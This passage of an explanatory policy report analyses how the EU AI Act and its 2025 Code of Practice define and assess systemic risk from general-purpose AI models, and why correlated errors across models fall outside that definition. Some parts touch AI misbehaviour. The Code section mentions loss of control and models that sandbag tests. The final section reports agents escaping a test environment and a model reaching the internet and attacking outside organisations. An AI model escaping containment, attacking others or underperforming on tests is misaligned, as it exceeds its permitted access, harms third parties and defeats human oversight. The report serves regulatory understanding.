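| Level: the risk is markedly greater in the most advanced models | Included if they help much more | Excluded if the bias is about the same |
| Any capability that the most advanced models have | Included | Included |

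Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the level reading prevails, partly because Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is a matter of degree. Suppose an older model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and the best new model adds 1 in 1,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.1 expected deaths a year for the old model and 10 for the new one. The type of risk is the same, but its level is a hundred times higher, so the risk is specific to the new model's capabilities.

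Their other main reason is that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and the amount of training computation, which would make little sense if the ability to write ordinary text were enough. They say the Code of Practice also describes the relevant capabilities narrowly.

The trials of novices in biology cannot show whether a risk is specific in this sense, because their comparison groups had no AI models. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who have the best models with people who have older ones.

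Shared errors are unlikely to count as systemic risk under the level reading. If an old model wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants and a new one wrongly rejects 8%, the risk falls as capabilities improve, so it does not count no matter how many employers use the new model. The Act defines systemic risk by models' strengths, but most of the correlated failures in the earlier experiments came from their weaknesses.

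Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so one could reply that correlation is itself a product of high capability. But the total number of shared errors may still fall as models become more accurate. A second reply, which seems stronger, is that firms trust better models with more important decisions, so each shared error does more harm. A provider could answer that the extra harm is specific to how firms use the model and not to what it can do.

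### What the recitals and the guidelines add

An EU law opens with numbered recitals, which explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

*Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, describes systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach". Hacker and colleagues cite this in support of the level reading. The phrase does suggest a matter of degree, but a model's reach need not depend on how advanced it is. The recital also includes the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content among systemic risks, and lists a model's reliability and fairness as factors that affect these risks. Models well behind the frontier can produce such content, so this part of the recital fits the broadest reading better.

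According to the next recital, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so a model should count as presenting them if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The premise supports the level reading, but the conclusion also covers models that have wide reach without particularly high capabilities.

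The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, provide the clearest evidence against the broadest reading, under which a risk could count as systemic if it came from any capability of the most advanced models. The guidelines allow a provider to argue that its model presents no systemic risks because it lacks high-impact capabilities. This argument works only if less advanced models cannot pose systemic risks. Under the broadest reading they could, because they share some capabilities with the most advanced models, such as writing text.

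The guidelines are less clear on whether the type or the level of risk matters, since a provider could make the same argument under either reading. Their introduction describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which fits the type reading better. But that reading would leave providers with very few risks to assess and would probably exclude some of the weapons and cyber risks that recital 110 names. The level reading is therefore the most plausible of the three, though it leaves parts of both recitals unexplained.

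The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under either reading, the standard changes as the best models improve, and the Commission confirms in its guidelines that it is not a fixed level of capability. Hacker and colleagues object that a model could lose its classification when better ones appear, even if neither the model nor its uses had changed. They add that when many models perform about equally well during a plateau, it is unclear which are the most advanced.

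Two details in the guidelines weaken the first objection. When a provider contests a model's classification, the Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The computation used to train a model also does not change when a rival releases a better one, so a model above the Act's threshold stays above it unless the Commission raises the threshold. The objection still applies to the definition of systemic risk. If "specific" refers to the level of risk, a danger specific to the best models in one year may be common to most models two years later.

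### Impact on the Union market

One possible reading of the phrase "impact on the Union market" limits it to economic interests. The Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support its internal market, and many of the Act's rules derive from product safety law. On this reading, discrimination or false information would count only to the extent that it had economic effects.

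Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading. They argue that law creates and shapes the internal market and that fundamental rights are part of that legal order, so a serious violation of rights is already an impact on the market. They admit that the wording does not prove this. Article 3(65) treats harm to fundamental rights as a cause of an impact on the market, which suggests that the two are separate.

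This dispute probably matters less than the one about "specific". An epidemic would close businesses across the EU, and a hiring tool that shuts qualified people out of a whole sector affects the labour market directly. The narrow reading would mainly exclude harms with little visible economic effect, such as violations of privacy or dignity.

The EU's definition of systemic risk in finance also mentions the internal market, but it requires the damage to come from a disruption in the financial system. Article 3(65) of the AI Act names no system that has to be disrupted. The risk that someone uses an advanced model to poison a city's water supply could therefore meet the Act's definition, even if every institution in the country would keep working.

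### Down the value chain

The Act requires that a systemic risk can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from a model's provider down to its users. Financial contagion also spreads, but between institutions of the same kind, as when losses pass along the chain of banks A, B and C.

Suppose a provider sells a model to three software companies, and each sells a diagnostic tool built on it to 200 hospitals. A fault in the model can reach all 600 hospitals through this chain, even if no hospital affects another. In financial terms, the hospitals have a common exposure, so this condition covers at least one form of correlated ecosystem risk, dependence on a single model.

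The Act's definition covers errors that separate models share less well. Suppose 300 hospitals use one provider's model, another 300 use a different provider's, and both models miss the same disease. The fault does not pass from one model to the other. Each provider could trace the fault down its own chain to 300 hospitals, but neither would see that the other's hospitals miss the same disease. A patient who sought a second opinion at a hospital in the other group would get the same wrong answer.

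The condition that a risk can spread along the chain of companies also fits the bioweapon case awkwardly, because a pathogen spreads from person to person and an attacker with direct access to a model needs no such chain. The natural answer is that the dangerous ability passes into every product built on the model, which gives more people access to it. The definition requires only that the risk can spread in this way, so a provider cannot rule out systemic risk by showing that it has not yet spread.

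### The chain reaction in recital 110

The Act comes closest to the financial meaning in recital 110. The last risk listed there is that one event leads to "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. This resembles Schwarcz's definition, in which a shock sets off a series of further failures.

The recital's mention of a chain reaction is weak support for reading "systemic risk" in its financial sense. The recital lists it among the matters that "international approaches" have identified as needing attention, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, and does not specify what links one failure to the next. An explosion at a chemical plant that set fire to the plants around it would fit, although no institution would have failed because it depended on another. A chain reaction that started with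 an AI model would also have to be specific to high-impact capabilities, because the recital cannot remove a condition that Article 3(65) imposes.

Even on a generous reading, a chain reaction covers only contagion, not common exposure like that of the five banks with the same bonds. The recital also mentions "disruptions of critical sectors", which could include many hospitals or banks failing at once for any reason. That phrase may better support an argument that the Act covers common exposure.

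### How a model comes under the rules

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, but the duties attach to models, and a model must first be general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks does not qualify, regardless of its size. One of the Commission's examples is a system that turns speech into text. The services for recognising spoken commands that Toups and colleagues studied would probably be excluded for this reason, however many errors they share.

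Article 51, reproduced on Holistic AI's *Article 51* page, gives two ways a general-purpose model can count as a model "with systemic risk". The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total rises to 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

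Providers plan such training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run starts. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. With that notification, a provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risks, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

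Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities alone should not be enough for classification, since a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. The existence of an exception supports their general point. But the Commission rejects the example because, in its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing, and the safeguards are part of how the provider fulfils that duty.

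The other route is designation. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, and how autonomously it can work
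- whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users.

Carey points out that the annex does not say how to weigh these criteria against one another. (He also gives a figure of 1,000,000 for end users, but the annex sets no number for them.)

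The figure of 10,000 business users has a much weaker effect than the computing threshold. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, and the model counts as one with systemic risk unless the Commission accepts an exception. Reaching 10,000 business users creates no duty to notify anyone. It only establishes one of the criteria for designation, and the Commission may still decide not to designate the model. If the Commission does designate it, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

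### Measuring reach

The Act does not define reach. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a definition and a way to measure reach. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

One proposal defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, and would count those who send it more than a set number of requests in a month. For a chatbot, the company that runs it would count registered users and use internet addresses to count people who have not registered. Many firms use a model through an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. An API account might serve a single researcher or an app with a million users, so the company behind the app would report its own users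 as well. A regulator would then add up the reports for each model.

Röttger and colleagues reject easier measures. Download counts and online mentions show how popular a model is, not how many people use it in a given month. Survey respondents can say that they use ChatGPT, but they can seldom say which version of which model answered them.

As an example, consider a model that took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and performs well below the best models. It is cheap and reliable, and many people in the EU use it:

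| Where people use the model | Users in one month |
|---|---|
| The developer's chatbot, registered users | 2,000,000 |
| The developer's chatbot, unregistered users | 300,000 |
| API accounts, all held by businesses | 12,000 |
| A homework app that holds one of those accounts | 1,500,000 |
| Total | 3,812,000 |

Unless the app's owner reports them, its 1.5 million users would appear as a single account. The total also counts some people twice. Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference, but that may be optimistic, because if a third of the app's users also used the chatbot, the total would be about 15% too high.

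They suggest that reach should become relevant at millions of users. They don't set an exact number because nobody outside the companies knows how usage is distributed. This model would probably qualify, and its 12,000 business users also exceed the business-user threshold in Annex XIII.

Suppose the model tends to steer girls away from engineering when they ask for career advice. The effect on each girl may be slight, but over millions of conversations it could change who applies to study engineering. Röttger and colleagues are concerned with such biases, including political bias, cultural bias and misleading answers about subjects such as climate change. They think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they also think the harms of widely used models are almost certainly occurring already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks of frontier models are.

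Röttger and colleagues count only people who use the model themselves, so if ten recruiters use a model to screen 100,000 applicants, its reach is ten. They exclude indirect exposure because nearly every internet user comes across AI output, and counting it would no longer distinguish one model from another. They also leave out models that few people use but that operate in critical settings such as hospitals, infrastructure and finance. Both choices are reasonable for a simple measure, but they exclude the victims in the main examples of correlated ecosystem risk, such as job seekers rejected by a shared hiring tool.

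### Whether designation can fill the gap

The model's bias in the example meets two of the three conditions in Article 3(65). It could affect the market because of the model's reach, and it can spread through the homework app and other products. But it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, at least on the level reading, because more capable models are not more biased in this way.

There is a good case that the Commission could designate the model anyway. Article 51 refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and the reference to impact would add nothing if only capabilities mattered. Annex XIII includes reach, and recital 111 treats it as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues conclude from these passages that taking reach into account is legally feasible.

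Hacker and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that a model must present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it before it can be classified, and that the Annex XIII criteria remain tied to that definition. If they are right, the Commission could not designate a model whose only danger is an ordinary bias that reaches a very large audience.

A valid designation can make up for a model's lack of frontier capabilities, but it does not clearly bring in a risk that fails the Act's definition of systemic risk. The provider of a designated model must assess and reduce systemic risks, and Article 3(65) still defines what those are. The provider of the biased model could therefore accept the designation, assess whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, find that it does not, and argue that the career advice falls outside its duties.

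The Commission could answer that this makes designation for impact pointless, and that a court should prefer an interpretation that gives every part of the Act some effect. An impact equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities would then also satisfy the first condition of Article 3(65). This argument has some merit, but to accept it a court would have to read "capabilities" in the definition as "capabilities or equivalent impact", even though the legislators used the longer phrase in Article 51 but not in Article 3(65).

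Designation also works one model at a time. If ten providers each sell a different model to 6,000 firms, no model reaches 10,000 business users, but all ten could still make the same mistakes for 60,000 firms. The Basel Committee's score for banks has the same weakness. The method that Röttger and colleagues propose partly avoids this problem by adding up a single model's users across all the companies that host it, but it does not add up the users of different models that behave alike.

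### The Digital Services Act

The legislators could have based the AI Act's rules on reach, as they did in the Digital Services Act. That law sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, and lists the risks that platforms and search engines above that size must assess.

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings in a model or service | High-impact capabilities, or designation | 45 million monthly users in the EU |
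| How the law describes systemic risk | One general definition | No definition; four listed categories |
| Link to the most advanced technology | Required | Not required |
| Impact on the Union market | Required | Not required |
| How harm spreads | From a model to products and their users | Among the users of a platform |

The four categories are illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. On a large enough platform, the bias in the career advice would fit the fundamental rights category, whether or not it was specific to advanced technology. But the model in the example would need almost twelve times as many users and would have to be part of a platform or a search engine.

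Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. A platform keeps its duties as long as it keeps its users, but a model can lose them by falling behind the frontier. The AI Act's requirement of a market impact also looks like a choice rather than a legal necessity, because both laws rest on Article 114 of the Treaty. But Hacker and colleagues also report criticism that the Digital Services Act's lack of a definition leaves the meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms, and that systemic harms are hard to tell from local ones.

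The Digital Services Act is only a partial model for addressing correlated failure across many systems. It covers more kinds of harm than the AI Act, but each company assesses its own service. Five platforms with 10 million users each could all use the same faulty system to recommend posts, and none of them would have to assess systemic risks.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a platform builds in an AI model. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that manages its risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties for the model, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this presumption works only if someone assesses the model and the platform together. They give the example of Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network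 X, where the images could spread immediately.

### Uncertainty as a legal category

Carey argues that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do. He says the legislators made that uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it. The threshold of 10^25 operations identifies certain models without indicating what is dangerous about them. What counts as a high-impact capability depends on what the best models can do at the time, so the legislators postponed the real decision. The Act leaves much of the content of systemic risk to the Code of Practice, which providers helped write.

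He illustrates the danger of basing rules on unsettled science with an example from EU fisheries law. To protect fish stocks, the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large fish and leave the small ones, because large fish pass on the genes for growth, but by then the assumption was written into law.

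Carey is right that the threshold does not explain the risk. A provider that knows its model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train knows that it must assess systemic risks, but not whether biased hiring is one of them. But he goes too far when he writes that the thresholds give no certainty about the future. A company can calculate how much computation training will take before it starts, so it can know in advance whether the presumption will apply. The Act is fairly clear about which models it covers, so the uncertainty is mostly about which risks their providers have to look for.

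Some of that uncertainty was hard to avoid. In 2023 nobody could have listed every danger of models that did not yet exist, and a fixed list might have become outdated. But legislators could have settled the dispute over "specific" with clearer wording, because they did not need to predict any new technology to decide whether a common error in a widely used model should count as systemic.

Carey also criticises the Act's distinction between models and systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a screening tool, that contains a model. The model's provider bears the duties concerning systemic risk, while a firm that builds a system on the model has few duties unless the use is high-risk. Yet the model can do harm only through such systems. This division matters a great deal for correlated ecosystem risk, because dependence builds up as thousands of firms separately choose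 similar products. The provider may not know how those firms use its model, and each firm knows only about its own product.

Carey acknowledges that stricter duties for the firms that build products could overburden small companies and spread risk management among many of them. These duties also would not reveal a correlated failure unless somebody compared the results across firms.

### What the 2026 amendments left in place

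The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), could have clarified these provisions but did not amend Article 3(64), Article 3(65), Article 51 or Annex XIII. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the only existing definition it changed in Article 3 was "safety component", which helps to decide whether a system is high-risk. It also added definitions of small and medium-sized companies.

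The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has sole responsibility for enforcing the Act's rules on AI systems within very large platforms and search engines. The Office is therefore better placed to see how a model and a platform interact, but this does not change which risks count as systemic.

The Omnibus also kept the Commission's power to adjust the classification rules through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can use them to change the threshold of 10^25 operations, add benchmarks and update the criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111 suggests that thresholds could take account of how many users a model may affect. The Commission could therefore give reach more weight in deciding which models to cover, but removing the word "specific" from Article 3(65) would require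 new legislation.

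## What the 2025 Code of Practice makes providers assess

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it gives few details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, explains in more detail how a provider should find, measure and limit these risks. The Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and included several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts.

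Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Two ways onto the list

To identify systemic risks under Measure 2.1 of the chapter, signatories search for any risk from their model that meets the Act's tests, and they add four specified risks regardless of what they find.

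In the open search, the provider first lists potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. It works from five broad types, which match the interests named in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider has to consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or its panel of independent scientists. It then analyses the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which are systemic.

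The specified systemic risks are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
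- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Providers must therefore always assess the risk that a model could help someone with a biological weapon. A provider cannot leave this risk out by arguing that older models give similar help, because the Code already classifies it as systemic. The provider could cite the mid-2025 trial in which novices gained little in the laboratory as evidence in the assessment, but not as a reason to skip it.

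All four risks arise from what one model can or might do. Harmful manipulation comes closest to a society-wide problem, but a signatory still assesses it by testing how well its own model persuades and deceives.

### From scenario to release

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code is about to release a model with extensive knowledge of viruses. The provider first writes scenarios, such as one in which a person with little training uses the model to grow a pathogen, and another in which a trained biologist uses it to make a known virus spread more easily. The Code lets the provider decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and level of detail are appropriate.

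The provider next gathers information that does not depend on its model, for example from scientific papers, incident databases and interviews with experts. It also tests the model, which can include sets of questions, attempts by specialists to get around the safeguards, and trials that compare people with and without access to the model. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario would, and must guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider searches for qualified ones and finds none, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

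The provider uses these results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a label such as "moderate". The provider then compares the model with risk tiers it defined beforehand. For a specified systemic risk, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and there must be at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

For example, a provider could set a tier where a model makes novices twice as likely to complete a dangerous procedure. If a trial finds that novices are 1.5 times as likely to complete it with the model, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 2.4, the best estimate is below the tier. But the Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, so the provider should either run a larger trial or act as if the model had reached the tier.

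A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as delaying the release, removing dangerous material from the training data, blocking certain requests or limiting access to vetted users, and then reassess the risks. It explains its decision in a report that the AI Office normally receives by the time the model is released. It usually has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

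Each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees an advantage in setting the risk tiers beforehand, since a provider then can't relax its standards just before a launch. But two providers can choose different tiers for the same danger, whereas the Basel Committee applies one cut-off score to all the banks in its sample.

### Where the Code looks beyond one model

Several passages in Appendix 1 of the chapter concern wide use, chain reactions or other AI systems. They differ in weight:

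| What Appendix 1 mentions | Its role in the open search |
|---|---|
| The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential |
| It has a significant impact on the Union market | Essential |
| That impact can spread at scale across the value chain | Essential |
| The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Contributing |
| The risk increases with the model's reach | Contributing |
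| Numbers of business users and end users | Possible source |
| Collusion, poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems | Possible source |
| Interactions with other AI models and systems | Possible source |
| Concentration of power | Example |
| Risks to critical sectors, economic security or non-discrimination | Example |

A contributing characteristic can support the case that a risk is systemic, but it can't replace an essential one. A risk could therefore reach every employer in Europe and set off a chain reaction, yet not count as systemic because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. A possible source is a factor that might give rise to a systemic risk. The examples give the provider a starting point for its first list, but each must still meet the essential conditions. The chapter also requires signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in light of Article 3(65) when in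 doubt, so the appendix cannot easily widen the Act's definition.

The item on chain reactions, which the Code calls "compounding or cascading", is the closest to financial contagion. The items on collusion and conflict concern several AI systems. For example, two companies' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high together. But these items do not cover errors that models share without interacting, such as when two models reject the same applicant.

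The item on user numbers counts people who use the model directly and people who use a product that contains it. Like the measure of reach that Röttger and colleagues proposed, it leaves out the applicants whom those users screen. The chapter does not define "concentration of power". The term could mean that a few companies supply most of the world's AI, which is close to the supplier concentration that worries financial supervisors, or that a small group uses AI to seize political control.

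Outside the appendix, a recital tells providers to consider how quickly people are adopting models. A list of possible safety measures also includes techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", but providers can choose other measures instead.

Appendix 1 might support a broad reading of "specific", because it treats a risk's tendency to grow with a model's capabilities as a contributing characteristic rather than an essential one. If a risk had to be markedly greater in the most advanced models to be specific to them, nearly every risk that met the essential condition would also have this tendency, and there would be little reason to list it separately.

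The drafters, however, took a narrow view. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs say the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk is specific to frontier capabilities. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Their statement is not law, but given what it says, they are unlikely to have meant the appendix to cover ordinary errors of widely used models.

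### Job applicants in the open search

The Code does not apply to the pymetrics models, because they are not general-purpose. A comparable case within its scope would involve five signatories that each sell an advanced language model. Employers across the EU would use products built on these models to screen CVs, and all five models would reject many of the same good applicants.

A provider could include this risk in its first list. Non-discrimination and economic security are among the examples that signatories must draw on, and Appendix 1 names discriminatory bias and unreliable performance as possible sources of systemic risk. Even if the rejected applicants share no characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as sex or ethnic origin, the provider could treat the pattern as a risk to society as a whole.

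On the most plausible reading of the Act, a mistake that weaker models make at least as often is not specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider would probably exclude the risk when it applied the essential conditions. The provider could record this reasoning in its report to the AI Office and assess the risk no further.

A more cautious provider might keep the risk on the list and test its model on CVs from well-qualified people. The test would show how often its own model wrongly rejects them, but not whether the other four models reject the same people.

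The provider could learn more by running the CVs through its competitors' models, much as researchers did when they measured shared errors. The Code mentions market analysis as a way to gather information, but its example is about what other models can do, and the Code does not require a joint test. Even a joint test would not show which instructions employers give the models, where they set the pass mark or whether a recruiter checks the results, and no signatory can see the decisions that employers make with a competitor's model.

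Monitoring after release has a similar gap. Signatories have to consider methods such as collecting feedback from users and talking to affected groups. But the users here are recruiters, who know only their own firm's decisions, and applicants may not know that a model read their CV, let alone which one. Signatories also have to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A rejected application would rarely look like a serious incident, even if the applicant had already been rejected nine times.

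The provider would then have to decide what level of shared error is acceptable. For risks other than the four specified, it may use other criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable, so it could set a maximum error rate. It might meet that target by correcting cases that competitors' models already get right. The audit of Amazon's text service found that such improvements can leave unchanged the number of cases that every service fails.

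The AI Office is better placed than any provider to find the pattern, because it receives reports from all the signatories. It could also run the same CVs through all five models and publish how often the models fail on the same ones. Measure 2.1 would then require each signatory to consider the results in its open search, though the risk would still have to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

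The Code works much better when many institutions depend on one dangerous model. If copies of an agent in hundreds of hospitals could attack the networks around them, the provider would have to assess this under cyber offence and loss of control. The provider's estimate of severity would depend partly on the number of hospitals. The provider would therefore be assessing a correlated ecosystem risk, but only because the same flaw is also a severe model-level hazard.

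### Similarly safe models

Signatories can skip some of the work for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". The earlier model must have gone through the full process with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The provider must also know that model in detail, which the Code presumes if the provider built it, and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

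A new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference between the models, and has no other good reason, to expect materially more risk.

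The provider is then not required to have outside evaluators test the new model for that risk before release, or to give evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also does not have to update its report every six months.

This rule makes sense for many dangers from one model's capabilities. If an older model gives little help with weapons, a cheaper version with the same abilities is unlikely to give much more. But the rule compares models one at a time, so it does not capture the added risk of having many similar models in use. This is an inference from how the rule works, since the Code does not address the question.

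A provider might identify wrongful rejection of applicants as a systemic risk, have a reference model that rejects 8% of good applicants, and then release a cheaper model with the same error rate. A good applicant whom the old model rejects has a 92% chance of passing at a firm that uses the new one if the two models' mistakes are independent, but no chance if the mistakes are the same. The new model can qualify as similarly safe in both cases. A near-copy would qualify most easily because it has the fewest differences that could cause concern, and twenty near-copies could qualify one after another.

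A determined regulator might argue that a future in which most employers use models from the same family is a "materially different" scenario from one in which few do. But the rule covers risk stemming from the new model, and the provider could reply that the extra harm stems from how many firms chose similar models.

Having many similar models can also increase the risk of a severe attack. If each of ten models has safeguards that stop a particular attacker 90% of the time, and the safeguards fail independently, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the same trick works on either all ten or none, the chance is 10%. Shared weaknesses would make this attacker less likely to succeed at all, but a successful trick would work on every model. An assessment that compares one model with its predecessor measures neither effect.

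The Code's security requirements do depend on other providers' models. A model is exempt from them if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the exempt model, so the existence of other models reduces the danger. When models share errors, other models increase the danger, because each additional model that makes the same mistake leaves fewer alternatives for the people affected by it.

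### Discrimination in the drafts

Earlier drafts of the Code gave discrimination more prominence. The first draft, of November 2024, named six types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, of March 2025, listed four types that signatories always had to assess, which correspond to those in the final text. It moved discrimination to a separate list of other risks for potential consideration.

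Civil-society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that this sidelined fundamental rights. They were concerned that companies would treat anything outside the compulsory list as optional, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights.

The final text is firmer than the March draft on this point. When signatories compile their first list of risks, they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. So they have to consider discrimination, though they may decide that it is not systemic. CSET likewise says providers are expected to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in addition to the four specified risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which announced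 the start of enforcement in August 2026, named threats to fundamental rights alongside the specified four.

This answers the complaint that the Code ignores fundamental rights, but not the complaint that it treats them as less important. A provider must assess weapons risks even if it doubts that they are specific to its model's capabilities, but it can stop considering discrimination risks because of the same doubt. The Commission's press release suggests that it would expect a good explanation for this, but the press release cannot remove the condition from the Act.

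Keeping large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list would have helped most where thousands of firms use one model that treats the same group unfairly. The model's provider would have had to test for that bias and justify the result. The requirement would have helped less with the five models that reject the same people, because each provider would still have tested only its own model. It might also not have covered arbitrary rejections, such as those of people from one small college, if they did not disadvantage a legally protected group.

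### What companies' published frameworks cover

The Code requires each signatory to write a safety and security framework that describes how the company assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. Several companies already had similar documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Neither had a category for discrimination or for errors shared with other companies' models.

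These documents are limited evidence of how companies apply the Code. OpenAI published its framework before the Code was final, so the fact that its tracked categories leave out harmful manipulation does not show a breach. A company can also address discrimination through other policies. The AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model, including a description of the open search, while the public may see only a summary. Signatories must publish even the summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit because it makes outside scrutiny harder.

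The published frameworks suggest which risks companies found easiest to turn into tests and thresholds. A company can measure whether its model finds flaws in software without knowing about its competitors' customers. It would need far more information to set a threshold for how many people may be failed by every system they deal with.

### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions were about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

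Two incidents that summer drew closer attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. During tests at Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

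In November, the Commission sent further questions asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

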